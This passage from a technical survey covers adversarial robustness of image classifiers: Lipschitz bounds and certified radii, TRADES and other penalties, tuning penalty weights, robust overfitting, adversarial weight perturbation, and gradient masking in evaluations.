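The network in the fourth row is smaller than the one in the first and uses the same loss, but its adversarial accuracy is 14 points higher and its clean accuracy is 7.5 points higher. Most of this gain is probably due to the synthetic images, although the fourth network also trained for much longer and used weight averaging, which keeps a running mean of the weights during training. Changing the loss in the last row adds 0.4 points.

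The disagreement penalty has some indirect benefit because it can use unlabelled data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes a version in which a network trained in the standard way first labels the additional images. A new network then trains on those labels, with the KL penalty added to the loss for each of these images.

Larger networks help too. RobustBench lists 70.69% for a TRADES model from the same 2023 work that uses the much larger WRN-70-16 architecture, though this model also used more synthetic images.

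The original lead of TRADES over adversarial training may have had little to do with its formula. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that plain PGD training could match nearly all of the later methods if it stopped before robust overfitting began. A fair test of a new disagreement penalty therefore uses the same data, architecture, weight averaging and stopping rule for both methods, and tunes the baseline's β as carefully as the new method's weight.

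## Limiting how much the network amplifies a change in its input

Limiting how much a network can amplify any change to any input lets a developer prove that an individual image has no adversarial example within the budget. Disagreement, gradient and curvature penalties do not guarantee this, because a disagreement penalty depends on the perturbed image that the training attack finds, and the other two depend on derivatives at a few points. However, networks trained to give guarantees against large perturbations are less accurate on clean images.

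### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − y‖₂ for all inputs x and y. If f returns the logits and L = 9, changing an image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 moves the logits by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.9.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so developers work with an upper bound. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W lengthens a change by at most the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value. ReLU never lengthens a change. Since each layer acts on the output of the one before, the factors multiply:

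L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

Three layers with spectral norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 therefore amplify a change by at most 9.

The true constant may be far lower, because the network reaches the bound only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose each layer has two units and scales them separately, by 2 and 0.5 in the first layer, 0.5 and 3 in the second, and 1.5 and 1.5 in the third. The spectral norms are again 2, 3 and 1.5, so the bound is 9. But the network multiplies a change in the first input by 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, and a change in the second by 0.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 2.25. The true constant is therefore 2.25, a quarter of the bound, and the gap can widen with every added layer.

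Semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, can give tighter bounds by considering the layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports lowering the bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58 in this way.

### From a bound to a certified radius

If a network is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, a change of length r moves the logits by at most L·r. An attacker does best to split this movement equally between lowering the top logit and raising the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by √2·L·r. The prediction therefore can't change within the radius

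r = (top logit − runner-up) / (√2 · L)

If the score for cat exceeds the score for dog by 1 and the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is L = 9, the certified radius is 0.079. With the true constant of 2.25, it would be 0.314. The guarantee remains valid when the bound is loose, but it covers a smaller radius.

The Jacobian bound of Jakubovitz and Giryes has the same form but holds only as far from the input as the logits stay linear. The Lipschitz constant L applies everywhere, so no attack that perturbs the input by less than this radius can change the prediction.

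A large lead does not guarantee robustness unless L is also small. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, plot an ordinary network's lead around a CIFAR-10 image. The lead is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

The radius guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

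When L is known, certifying an image takes only one run of the network. Other methods need more computation. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that this requires thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and that the guarantee holds only with high probability.

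### Penalising the norms of the layers

Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in 2014, also computed bounds on how much each layer could amplify a change. The bounds were large, and they suggested penalising them during training. This requires the spectral norm of every layer, which developers estimate by power iteration:

1. Start from a random vector v of length 1.
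2. Multiply v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Repeat, and take the length of Wv as the estimate.

For a matrix with singular values of 2 and 1 and a start midway between their directions, the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. They approach the true value from below. An underestimate of L is harmless in a penalty, but it makes the radius in a certificate too large. Using 1.58 instead of 2 would overstate the radius by 26%. Brau and colleagues point to a newer method, Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

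Weight decay is a poor substitute even within a single layer. It gives the same penalty to a 100 by 100 matrix whose singular values are all 1 and to one with a single singular value of 10 and the rest zero, although the second can amplify a change ten times as much.

A penalty that adds up the layers' squared spectral norms has the same flaw as weight decay in the toy network with two weights, because amplification depends on the product of the layers' norms. LiResNet, an earlier network by Hu and others, is trained with a penalty on the product instead.

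Parseval networks, which Cisse and others proposed in 2017, aim for weight matrices whose singular values are all 1. Such a matrix is orthogonal and preserves the length of every change. The penalty for each layer is

R = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

where I is the identity matrix and the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. With β and the step size both set to ½, a descent step on R alone changes each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A value of 2.5 would jump to a size of 4.1 and keep growing, so the developer first rescales W to bring its spectral norm to 1 or less.

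Orthogonal layers also make the product bound much tighter, because they stretch no direction more than another. But every update on the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few corrective steps between updates. The small errors that remain compound across layers, so twenty layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.05, could together amplify a change by a factor of 2.65.

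A penalty on layer norms can still lead to a valid certificate. After training, the developer computes an upper bound on each norm, multiplies the bounds together, and uses the product as L, however large it is. This doesn't work for a penalty on sampled inputs. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises pairs of inputs whose outputs lie too far apart relative to a chosen L. On CIFAR-10, 95% of sampled pairs still exceeded the limit after training, and the average stretch was 2.5 times the chosen L. The paper therefore claims only empirical robustness.

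Other networks build the limit into their layers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute each weight matrix from free parameters V as

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which is orthogonal for any V of full rank. They compared these layers with penalised ones in the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using 4 million synthetic images. The orthogonal network had 87.2% clean accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. The penalised network reached 86.7% and 54.2%, so a penalty can do almost as well as a hard constraint.

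### Penalising score differences and training for a margin

The factor √2·L allows for the worst case, in which the top logit falls while the runner-up rises, but the two logits often move together. Suppose a change of size u in some direction raises the cat logit by 3u and the dog logit by 2.5u, and no other direction matters. The Lipschitz constant of the pair of logits is 3.9, so a lead of 1 gives a radius of 0.18. But the lead changes by only 0.5u, so the decision boundary is 2 away.

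Hein and Andriushchenko used this in 2017. They divide the lead over each rival class by the largest gradient of that score difference near the image, and take the smallest result as the guaranteed radius. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is accordingly the average, over training images and pairs of classes, of

‖∇ₓz_j − ∇ₓz_k‖₂²

The penalty is computed only from the gradients at the training images, while the guarantee depends on the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood. Training with the penalty therefore makes large radii more likely but does not certify them.

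Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds the certificate into the loss. For each image, the developer computes L and subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct logit before taking the cross-entropy. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary loss for a cat is 0.41. With ε = 0.5, it becomes 0.70 if L = 1 and 5.68 if L = 9. Training can lower this loss by increasing the correct logit's lead or by reducing L.

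This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss within the budget, because no attack can shrink a lead by more than √2·L·ε. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss, because its attack may miss the worst case.

Later versions change how much each image counts in the loss. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small L can't give every image a large lead, so pushing already safe images further from the boundary wastes capacity. They multiply the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after the subtraction. The factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9. In a small CIFAR-10 network, their loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

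### A convex method for shallow networks

Gradient descent on a Lipschitz penalty may settle on poor weights. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, avoid part of this problem for networks with one hidden layer and a single numerical output. They minimise

½ · (sum of squared errors) + β · ρ

where √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from semidefinite programming.

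The main obstacle is that ReLU units switch on and off as the weights change. For inputs of 1, 2 and −1, a unit with a positive weight w outputs w, 2w and 0. As long as the unit stays on for the first two inputs and off for the third, its output is linear in w. The method exploits this in three steps:

1. Take a trained network and record which units are on for each training sample.
2. Fix that pattern and the output layer's weights, and compute the auxiliary variables of the Lipschitz bound.
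3. Solve for the hidden weights, which is now a convex problem, then recompute the auxiliary variables and repeat.

The starting network always satisfies the fixed pattern, so the result can't have a higher objective than the starting network. The result is the best solution for that pattern but may not be the best overall.

Yin and Lesage-Landry tested networks with 100 hidden units on small regression datasets. Compared with an existing solver for the same penalty, the method lowered the objective by an average of 4% to 7%, depending on the dataset. Using a random half of the recorded patterns made the objective worse on every dataset. Under PGD at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, the convex networks had the lowest median error on only some datasets. These are squared errors on regression tasks, so they can't be compared with the adversarial accuracy of an image classifier. Extending the method to deep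 networks is future work.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy can be too low, because the bound may be loose, and accuracy under attack can be too high, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. As *LiST* (2026) explains, the true figure lies between the two. Lai and colleagues measured both on BRONet-M, a CIFAR-10 network with 81.1% clean accuracy:

| ℓ2 budget | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Gap |
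|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the largest budget, more than a fifth of the test images have no certificate, yet AutoAttack can't make the network misclassify them. Some may be robust, and others may have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

The guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the published code for GloRo, another Lipschitz-margin training method. In one demonstration, a model was reported as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at ε = 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. Developers should therefore attack certified networks too, because a successful attack inside a certified radius reveals a bug.

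### The best certified results

The strongest published results for Lipschitz networks in 2025 and 2026 come from Lai and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, with an older network, AOL, for comparison:

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
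| BRONet-L, 2025 | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights, 2026 | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights, 2026 | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, 2026 | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Among networks trained without synthetic images, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 10 points below the smaller LipNeXt's. Without these images, enlarging LipNeXt improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this reduction to robust overfitting.

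LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by restricting each update to a rotation. It replaces convolutions with a one-pixel shift of some channels, which preserves the length of any change. On ImageNet, a version with 2 billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate model trained for an ℓ2 radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet.

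### Lipschitz networks beside adversarial training

A direct comparison in ℓ2 is difficult. The usual budget for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models is 0.5, which is larger than 108/255 (about 0.42). The main ℓ2 comparisons by Hu and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues include only certified methods.

A comparison is possible at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet-L there and quote published figures for SABR, a method that certifies against ℓ∞ changes by tracking the range of values each unit can take. The adversarially trained network is You and Lee's ResNet-18, which has almost the same clean accuracy as BRONet-L:

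| Network | Clean | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 adversarial training | 81.53% | 48.33% | none |
| BRONet-L | 81.6% | 21.0% | not reported |
| SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

Adversarial training has much higher accuracy under attack. The test puts BRONet-L at a disadvantage because its training targeted ℓ2 changes. Its certificates are also of little use here, since an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and a certified ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 1.9/255. SABR provides a guarantee at 8/255, and its certified accuracy is only 0.4 points below its accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is 30 points lower than that of adversarial training.

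Limiting L does not by itself reduce clean accuracy, because dividing all logits by L gives any network a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 without changing its predictions. The loss of accuracy comes from requiring a large lead relative to L. For example, two images from different classes can't both have a certified radius of ε if they are less than 2ε apart. In the usual architectures, ReLU makes a large relative lead harder to achieve because it discards negative values and so shrinks many changes. BRONet and similar networks therefore use an activation that sorts pairs of values without discarding any.

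Networks with a small Lipschitz constant may also need to be larger. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) discusses the law of robustness, a family of theorems showing that a network needs many more weights to fit the training data closely with a small Lipschitz constant than to fit the data without that constraint. Under certain assumptions about the data, the number of weights must be at least on the order of the number of training images times the number of values in each image. For CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million. The theorems don't give an exact threshold, but LipNeXt's results fit the general pattern. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%.

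On the full ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy, about 20 points below the adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Swin-B is a transformer, and standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

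## Setting the strength of the penalty and keeping training stable

Almost every penalty has a weight, λ or β, that the developer must choose, and the result also depends on when training stops. These choices can matter more than which penalty is used. On CIFAR-10, stopping adversarial training at the wrong time can lower adversarial accuracy by 8 points, whereas replacing PGD training with TRADES raises it by about one point when both stop at the right time.

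### A procedure for choosing the weight

1. Fix the norm, ε and the validation attack. If any of these changes later, the earlier runs are no longer comparable.
2. Hold out at least 1,000 training images for validation.
3. Train a network at each weight on a logarithmic grid, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and keep all other settings the same.
4. Plot clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy on the validation images, with one point per weight.
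5. Choose a point by a rule written down before the first run.
6. If the chosen weight is at the end of the grid, extend the grid. Otherwise, try a value or two on either side.
7. Run a stronger attack on the chosen network, once, using the test set.

The grid of penalty weights is logarithmic because a step of a given size affects robustness much more when the weight is small. In Zhang and colleagues' TRADES sweep on CIFAR-10, raising the weight β from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of adversarial accuracy, while raising it from 4 to 5 added 0.4.

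Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, followed a protocol of this kind for more than 150 networks. They trained two networks per setting, attacked 1,024 validation images with PGD-40 during training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest adversarial accuracy. They tested only the better network of each pair on the full test set, using a stronger mixture of attacks. When they trained their baseline ten times, adversarial accuracy varied by about ±0.23 points, so a gain of a few tenths from a single run is weak evidence of an improvement. Validation adds further noise, with a standard error of 1.6 points for 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, although the error is smaller for the difference between two networks tested on the same images.

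### Working through a published sweep

Zhang and colleagues tried ten values of β between 0.1 and 5 on a ResNet-18. Different rules pick different networks from this sweep:

| Rule | β | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest adversarial accuracy | 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |
| Smallest β within one point of the highest | 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| Highest sum of clean and adversarial accuracy | 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
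| Highest adversarial accuracy with at least 85% clean | 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |

A developer who sees the results before choosing a rule can justify any of these networks. The first rule also selects the last value on the grid, where adversarial accuracy was still rising, so that search isn't finished. β = 5 beats β = 4 by 0.39 points, about the same as the stated margin of error. Under the third rule, β = 3 and β = 2 almost tie, with sums of 133.49 and 133.44. These figures come from the test set, so they illustrate the rules but would be a poor basis for a real choice.

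On MNIST, the second rule picks β = 1. There, adversarial accuracy is 94.75%, compared with a maximum of 95.65%.

Sweeps are also the fairest way to compare two penalties, because their weights aren't directly comparable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) proposes a penalty called ARoW and varies its weight from 2.5 to 5. At 5, ARoW has 82.53% clean accuracy and 51.33% under AutoAttack, while TRADES at β = 6 has 82.41% and 49.63%. The clean accuracies are nearly equal, so ARoW's 1.7-point gain under AutoAttack can't come from trading away clean accuracy.

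### Weights that are too small or too large

During training, the developer should plot clean and adversarial accuracy on both training and validation images, along with the penalty R:

- If the weight is too small, clean accuracy is high, but adversarial accuracy is low even on the training images, and R stays large, as with TRADES at β = 0.1.
- If the weight is too large, R is close to zero and clean accuracy is low even on the training images. In the extreme case of identical outputs for every image, cross-entropy with ten classes stays at 2.30.
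- If adversarial accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the validation images, the problem is robust overfitting, and a larger weight may not be the answer.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tried to remedy robust overfitting by strengthening ordinary penalties on the network's weights. No setting removed the overfitting completely without also making the network fit the training images badly.

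*Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) finds that, in linear models, the most robust classifier comes from a penalty weight close to zero. If many classifiers fit the data perfectly, even a tiny penalty determines which of them training produces. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, however, robustness fell as the weight shrank. The thesis suggests that smaller weights might work for networks with enough capacity and training time, but this remains a hypothesis.

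### Why a weight does not carry over

To first order, the weight of a gradient penalty should equal the perturbation budget ε, so it should double when ε doubles. A KL penalty grows with ε even if its weight β stays the same. In the linear classifier used earlier, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the KL penalty about four times as large.

A published λ for a gradient penalty can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is known. If the software divides pixel values by 0.225 before they reach the network, the gradient with respect to the scaled values is 0.225 times the gradient with respect to the original pixels. A penalty on the scaled gradient then needs a λ 4.4 times as large to have the same effect, or 20 times as large if it uses the squared norm. If the code stores pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the factors are 255 and about 65,000.

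**Architecture.** *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the TRADES sweep for ResNet-10, a small network, and chooses β = 9 because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20. The usual choice for larger networks is β = 6.

The best training settings may depend on the amount of data and on when training stops. Gowal and colleagues trained TRADES with a slightly larger perturbation budget, 8.8/255, but tested at 8/255. This raised adversarial accuracy from 51.91% to 52.80% with CIFAR-10 images alone, but lowered it from 59.45% to 59.21% with 500,000 additional images. Their best weight decay coefficient was 0.0005 with early stopping, whereas Rice and colleagues found 0.005 best for networks trained to the end. The networks also differed, so stopping time may not explain the whole tenfold difference.

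### Warm-up schedules

At the start of training, the quickest way to reduce a strong penalty is often to make every output the same. A warm-up avoids this by increasing the weight gradually:

λ_t = λ · min(1, t/T_w)

where t is the epoch and T_w the length of the warm-up. With λ = 6 and T_w = 10, the weight is 0.6 in the first epoch, 3 in the fifth and 6 from the tenth onwards. The network can therefore learn to separate the classes before the penalty reaches full strength.

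A developer can gradually increase ε instead of λ. Halfway through a linear increase in ε, a gradient-type penalty is at half its final strength, but a KL penalty is at only about a quarter. CURE's gradual increase in the distance h serves a similar purpose. Under any schedule, the total loss is not comparable between epochs, so the developer should choose checkpoints by validation accuracy, not loss.

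You and Lee use a schedule that runs the other way. At epoch t of T, their loss is

(1 − t/T) · quadratic bound + (t/T) · ordinary adversarial loss

The bound produces larger gradients than the ordinary loss, which they consider useful for gaining robustness early in training. Once the network is fairly robust, the bound is too pessimistic and corrects it too strongly.

Some methods adjust the weight automatically by treating it as a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the network violates a stated limit.

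### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, more epochs rarely reduce test accuracy. Adversarial training is different. Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Adversarial accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They found the same pattern on three other datasets:

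| Dataset | ε in ℓ∞ | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The final ImageNet figure varied by almost 9 points, so the size of that drop is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the drop was only 2.7 points.

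A penalty doesn't prevent overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, adversarial accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't stop it, and they lowered peak accuracy. Larger networks reached higher peaks but also overfitted.

In adversarial training, the gap between adversarial accuracy on training images and on test images is unusually wide. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020) reports a ResNet-18 with 84% adversarial accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images after 200 epochs. For ordinary training, it reports a gap in clean accuracy of less than 10 points.

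### Early stopping and other simple remedies

The simplest remedy is to attack the validation images regularly during training and keep the checkpoint that classifies the most attacked images correctly. Clean accuracy is no substitute, because it doesn't measure the decline in robustness. Using 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues selected a ResNet-18 checkpoint with 53.1% adversarial accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 points below the best checkpoint of the run.

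They then tried other common remedies for overfitting. Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The "best" column relies on the test set to find the peak:

| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
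| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 additional images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the additional images raised the peak by more than half a point. Their final figure is low mainly because results swing widely between epochs, a problem that early stopping avoids. Weight decay still helps, since adversarial accuracy fell by 5 points when Gowal and colleagues removed it entirely.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

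θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.995, the weights from 200 steps ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones. The developer tests and deploys the averaged weights, θ′. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points of adversarial accuracy from averaging when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 0.73 points when they added more images. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

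Averaging can also replace the penalty weight β. With *Generalist++*, the method of Wang and colleagues, the developer instead chooses the proportions in which two networks are averaged.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu and colleagues, applies worst-case training to the weights as well as the images. If ρ(w) is the adversarial loss with weights w, the method minimises

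ρ(w + v) = ρ(w) + [ ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) ]

where v is a small change to the weights that raises the loss. The bracket acts as a penalty with a weight of 1, just as the attacker's gain does in ordinary adversarial training. To first order, it penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. One training step has four operations:

1. Perturb the images with PGD-10.
2. Change the weights by v, in the direction that most increases the average loss on the perturbed images.
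3. Compute the weight gradient at w + v.
4. Take a descent step with that gradient, then subtract v.

The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights, with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for each layer l. An absolute limit would make little sense in a ReLU network, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged.

On a ResNet-18, AWP raised peak adversarial accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%. In a separate comparison with a larger γ, final accuracy rose from 44.44% to 54.73%, so most of the overfitting disappeared. Values of γ from 0.001 to 0.005 worked well, but at 0.02 adversarial accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random changes to the weights did not help at any size.

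Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to a flatter loss around the weights, though their own tests show that flatness alone isn't enough. Of the networks they compared, the one with early stopping had the flattest loss but not the highest test accuracy, because it hadn't fitted the training images well enough. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also concludes that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that larger weight perturbations use up capacity the network needs to resist attacks on its inputs.

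### Additional and generated data

Extra data gives the largest gain of any remedy. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier, and adversarial accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41%. With a new selection of images, accuracy rose from 57.29% with 200,000 to 59.12% with 500,000, then fell to 58.89% with a million, probably because the largest set included less relevant pictures. The extra data also raised the best training length from 200 to 400 epochs, but doubling it again lowered accuracy by 1.4 points even with early stopping.

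Generated images have since taken this much further. The 2023 TRADES network, for example, was trained with 20 million of them. Robust overfitting remains a problem, though, and in 2026 Hu and colleagues blamed it for some of LipNeXt's results. In a 2025 thesis, Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all occur because networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly. Lin also adapts weight perturbation to single-step training, aiming to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

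### What each penalty costs per step

The table counts each forward or backward run on a mini-batch as one pass. Adversarial training with K attack steps takes 2K + 2 passes. The figures for CURE, local linearity, TRADES and AWP follow from the steps of each algorithm. Double backpropagation counts as five passes.

| Training | Passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 |
| Penalty on layer norms | 2, plus a few products with each weight matrix |
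| Adversarial, 1 step | 4 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 8 |
| CURE | about 10 |
| Local linearity, 2 steps | about 11 |
| Adversarial, 10 steps | 22 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 24 |
| Adversarial, 10 steps, with AWP | 24 |

Measured training times mostly agree with the pass counts. By count, AWP should add 9% to the time for ten-step training, and Wu and colleagues measured about 8%. Two-step local linearity should be 5.6 times faster than 30-step adversarial training, and the training hours from Qin and colleagues give a factor of 5.1. The exception is GradAlign, which comes to about 12 passes but took longer than PGD-10 in You and Lee's comparison, so the count is only a rough guide to training time.

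More attack steps bring diminishing returns. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, adversarial accuracy was 47.75% with two steps, 50.80% with ten and 51.31% with sixteen. Going from ten steps to sixteen added about half a point but required 55% more passes.

Tuning a penalty's weight can cancel out the compute that the penalty saves over adversarial training. Training a gradient-penalised network twice at each of five weights requires ten runs with five passes per training step, or 50 passes per step summed over the runs. Ten-step adversarial training has no penalty weight to tune, and two runs of it, with 22 passes per step each, total 44.

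### Whether the gains add up

Researchers have added AWP to several forms of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues report these accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using the best checkpoint on the test set:

| Base method | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 points |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 points |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.13 points |
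| Pre-training on other labelled images | 54.92% | 57.39% | 2.47 points |
| TRADES-type, 500,000 additional images | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.52 points |

TRADES alone adds 0.5 points to PGD training and AWP alone adds 1.4, but together they add 3.6. With 500,000 additional images, the benefit of AWP almost vanishes. Weight averaging also helps less with more data. This is probably because extra data, AWP and weight averaging all reduce overfitting, so each leaves less of it for the others to correct.

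Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES, weight averaging, the SiLU activation and a larger batch size separately added 1.11, 1.41, 0.80 and 0.88 points to a WRN-28-10, or 4.2 in total. Combining them raised a larger network, WRN-34-20, from 52.91% to 56.82%, a gain of 3.9 points. The gains therefore nearly added up, although the networks differ and most of the separate gains come from single settings chosen because they performed well.

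Other combinations helped less. Training with a larger perturbation budget brought PGD training to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES, but had no consistent effect on TRADES itself. A larger budget and TRADES both put more emphasis on robustness, so a developer who has tuned one has less to gain from the other. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) keeps TRADES at β = 6 and adds a second penalty with its own weight. As that weight rose from 0.05 to 0.4, clean and adversarial accuracy mostly increased at first and then fell, and the best value depended on the version of the penalty. Gowal and colleagues suspect that AWP and weight averaging also overlap, but they did not test the two together.

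## Testing whether adversarial accuracy has risen

Most attacks follow the input gradient, which most robustness penalties are designed to change. If training makes the gradient vanish or point in useless directions, measured adversarial accuracy rises even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget. A developer therefore needs several different attacks to tell whether a penalty made the network more robust or only harder to attack in one way.

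### How a penalty can mislead an attack

Scaling up a network's logits can shrink the loss gradient without removing any adversarial examples, as with the linear classifier earlier. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works until 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then stops changing the image.

Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero, so PGD on cross-entropy achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work.

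A gradient can also be large and still useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence causes this:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the network contains a step that has no derivative.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
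- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as a defence that repeatedly cleans the image before classifying it.

Penalties more often cause masking that the network learns, such as a loss that is flat at the training image and steep a short distance away.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, including the method of Mądry and colleagues.

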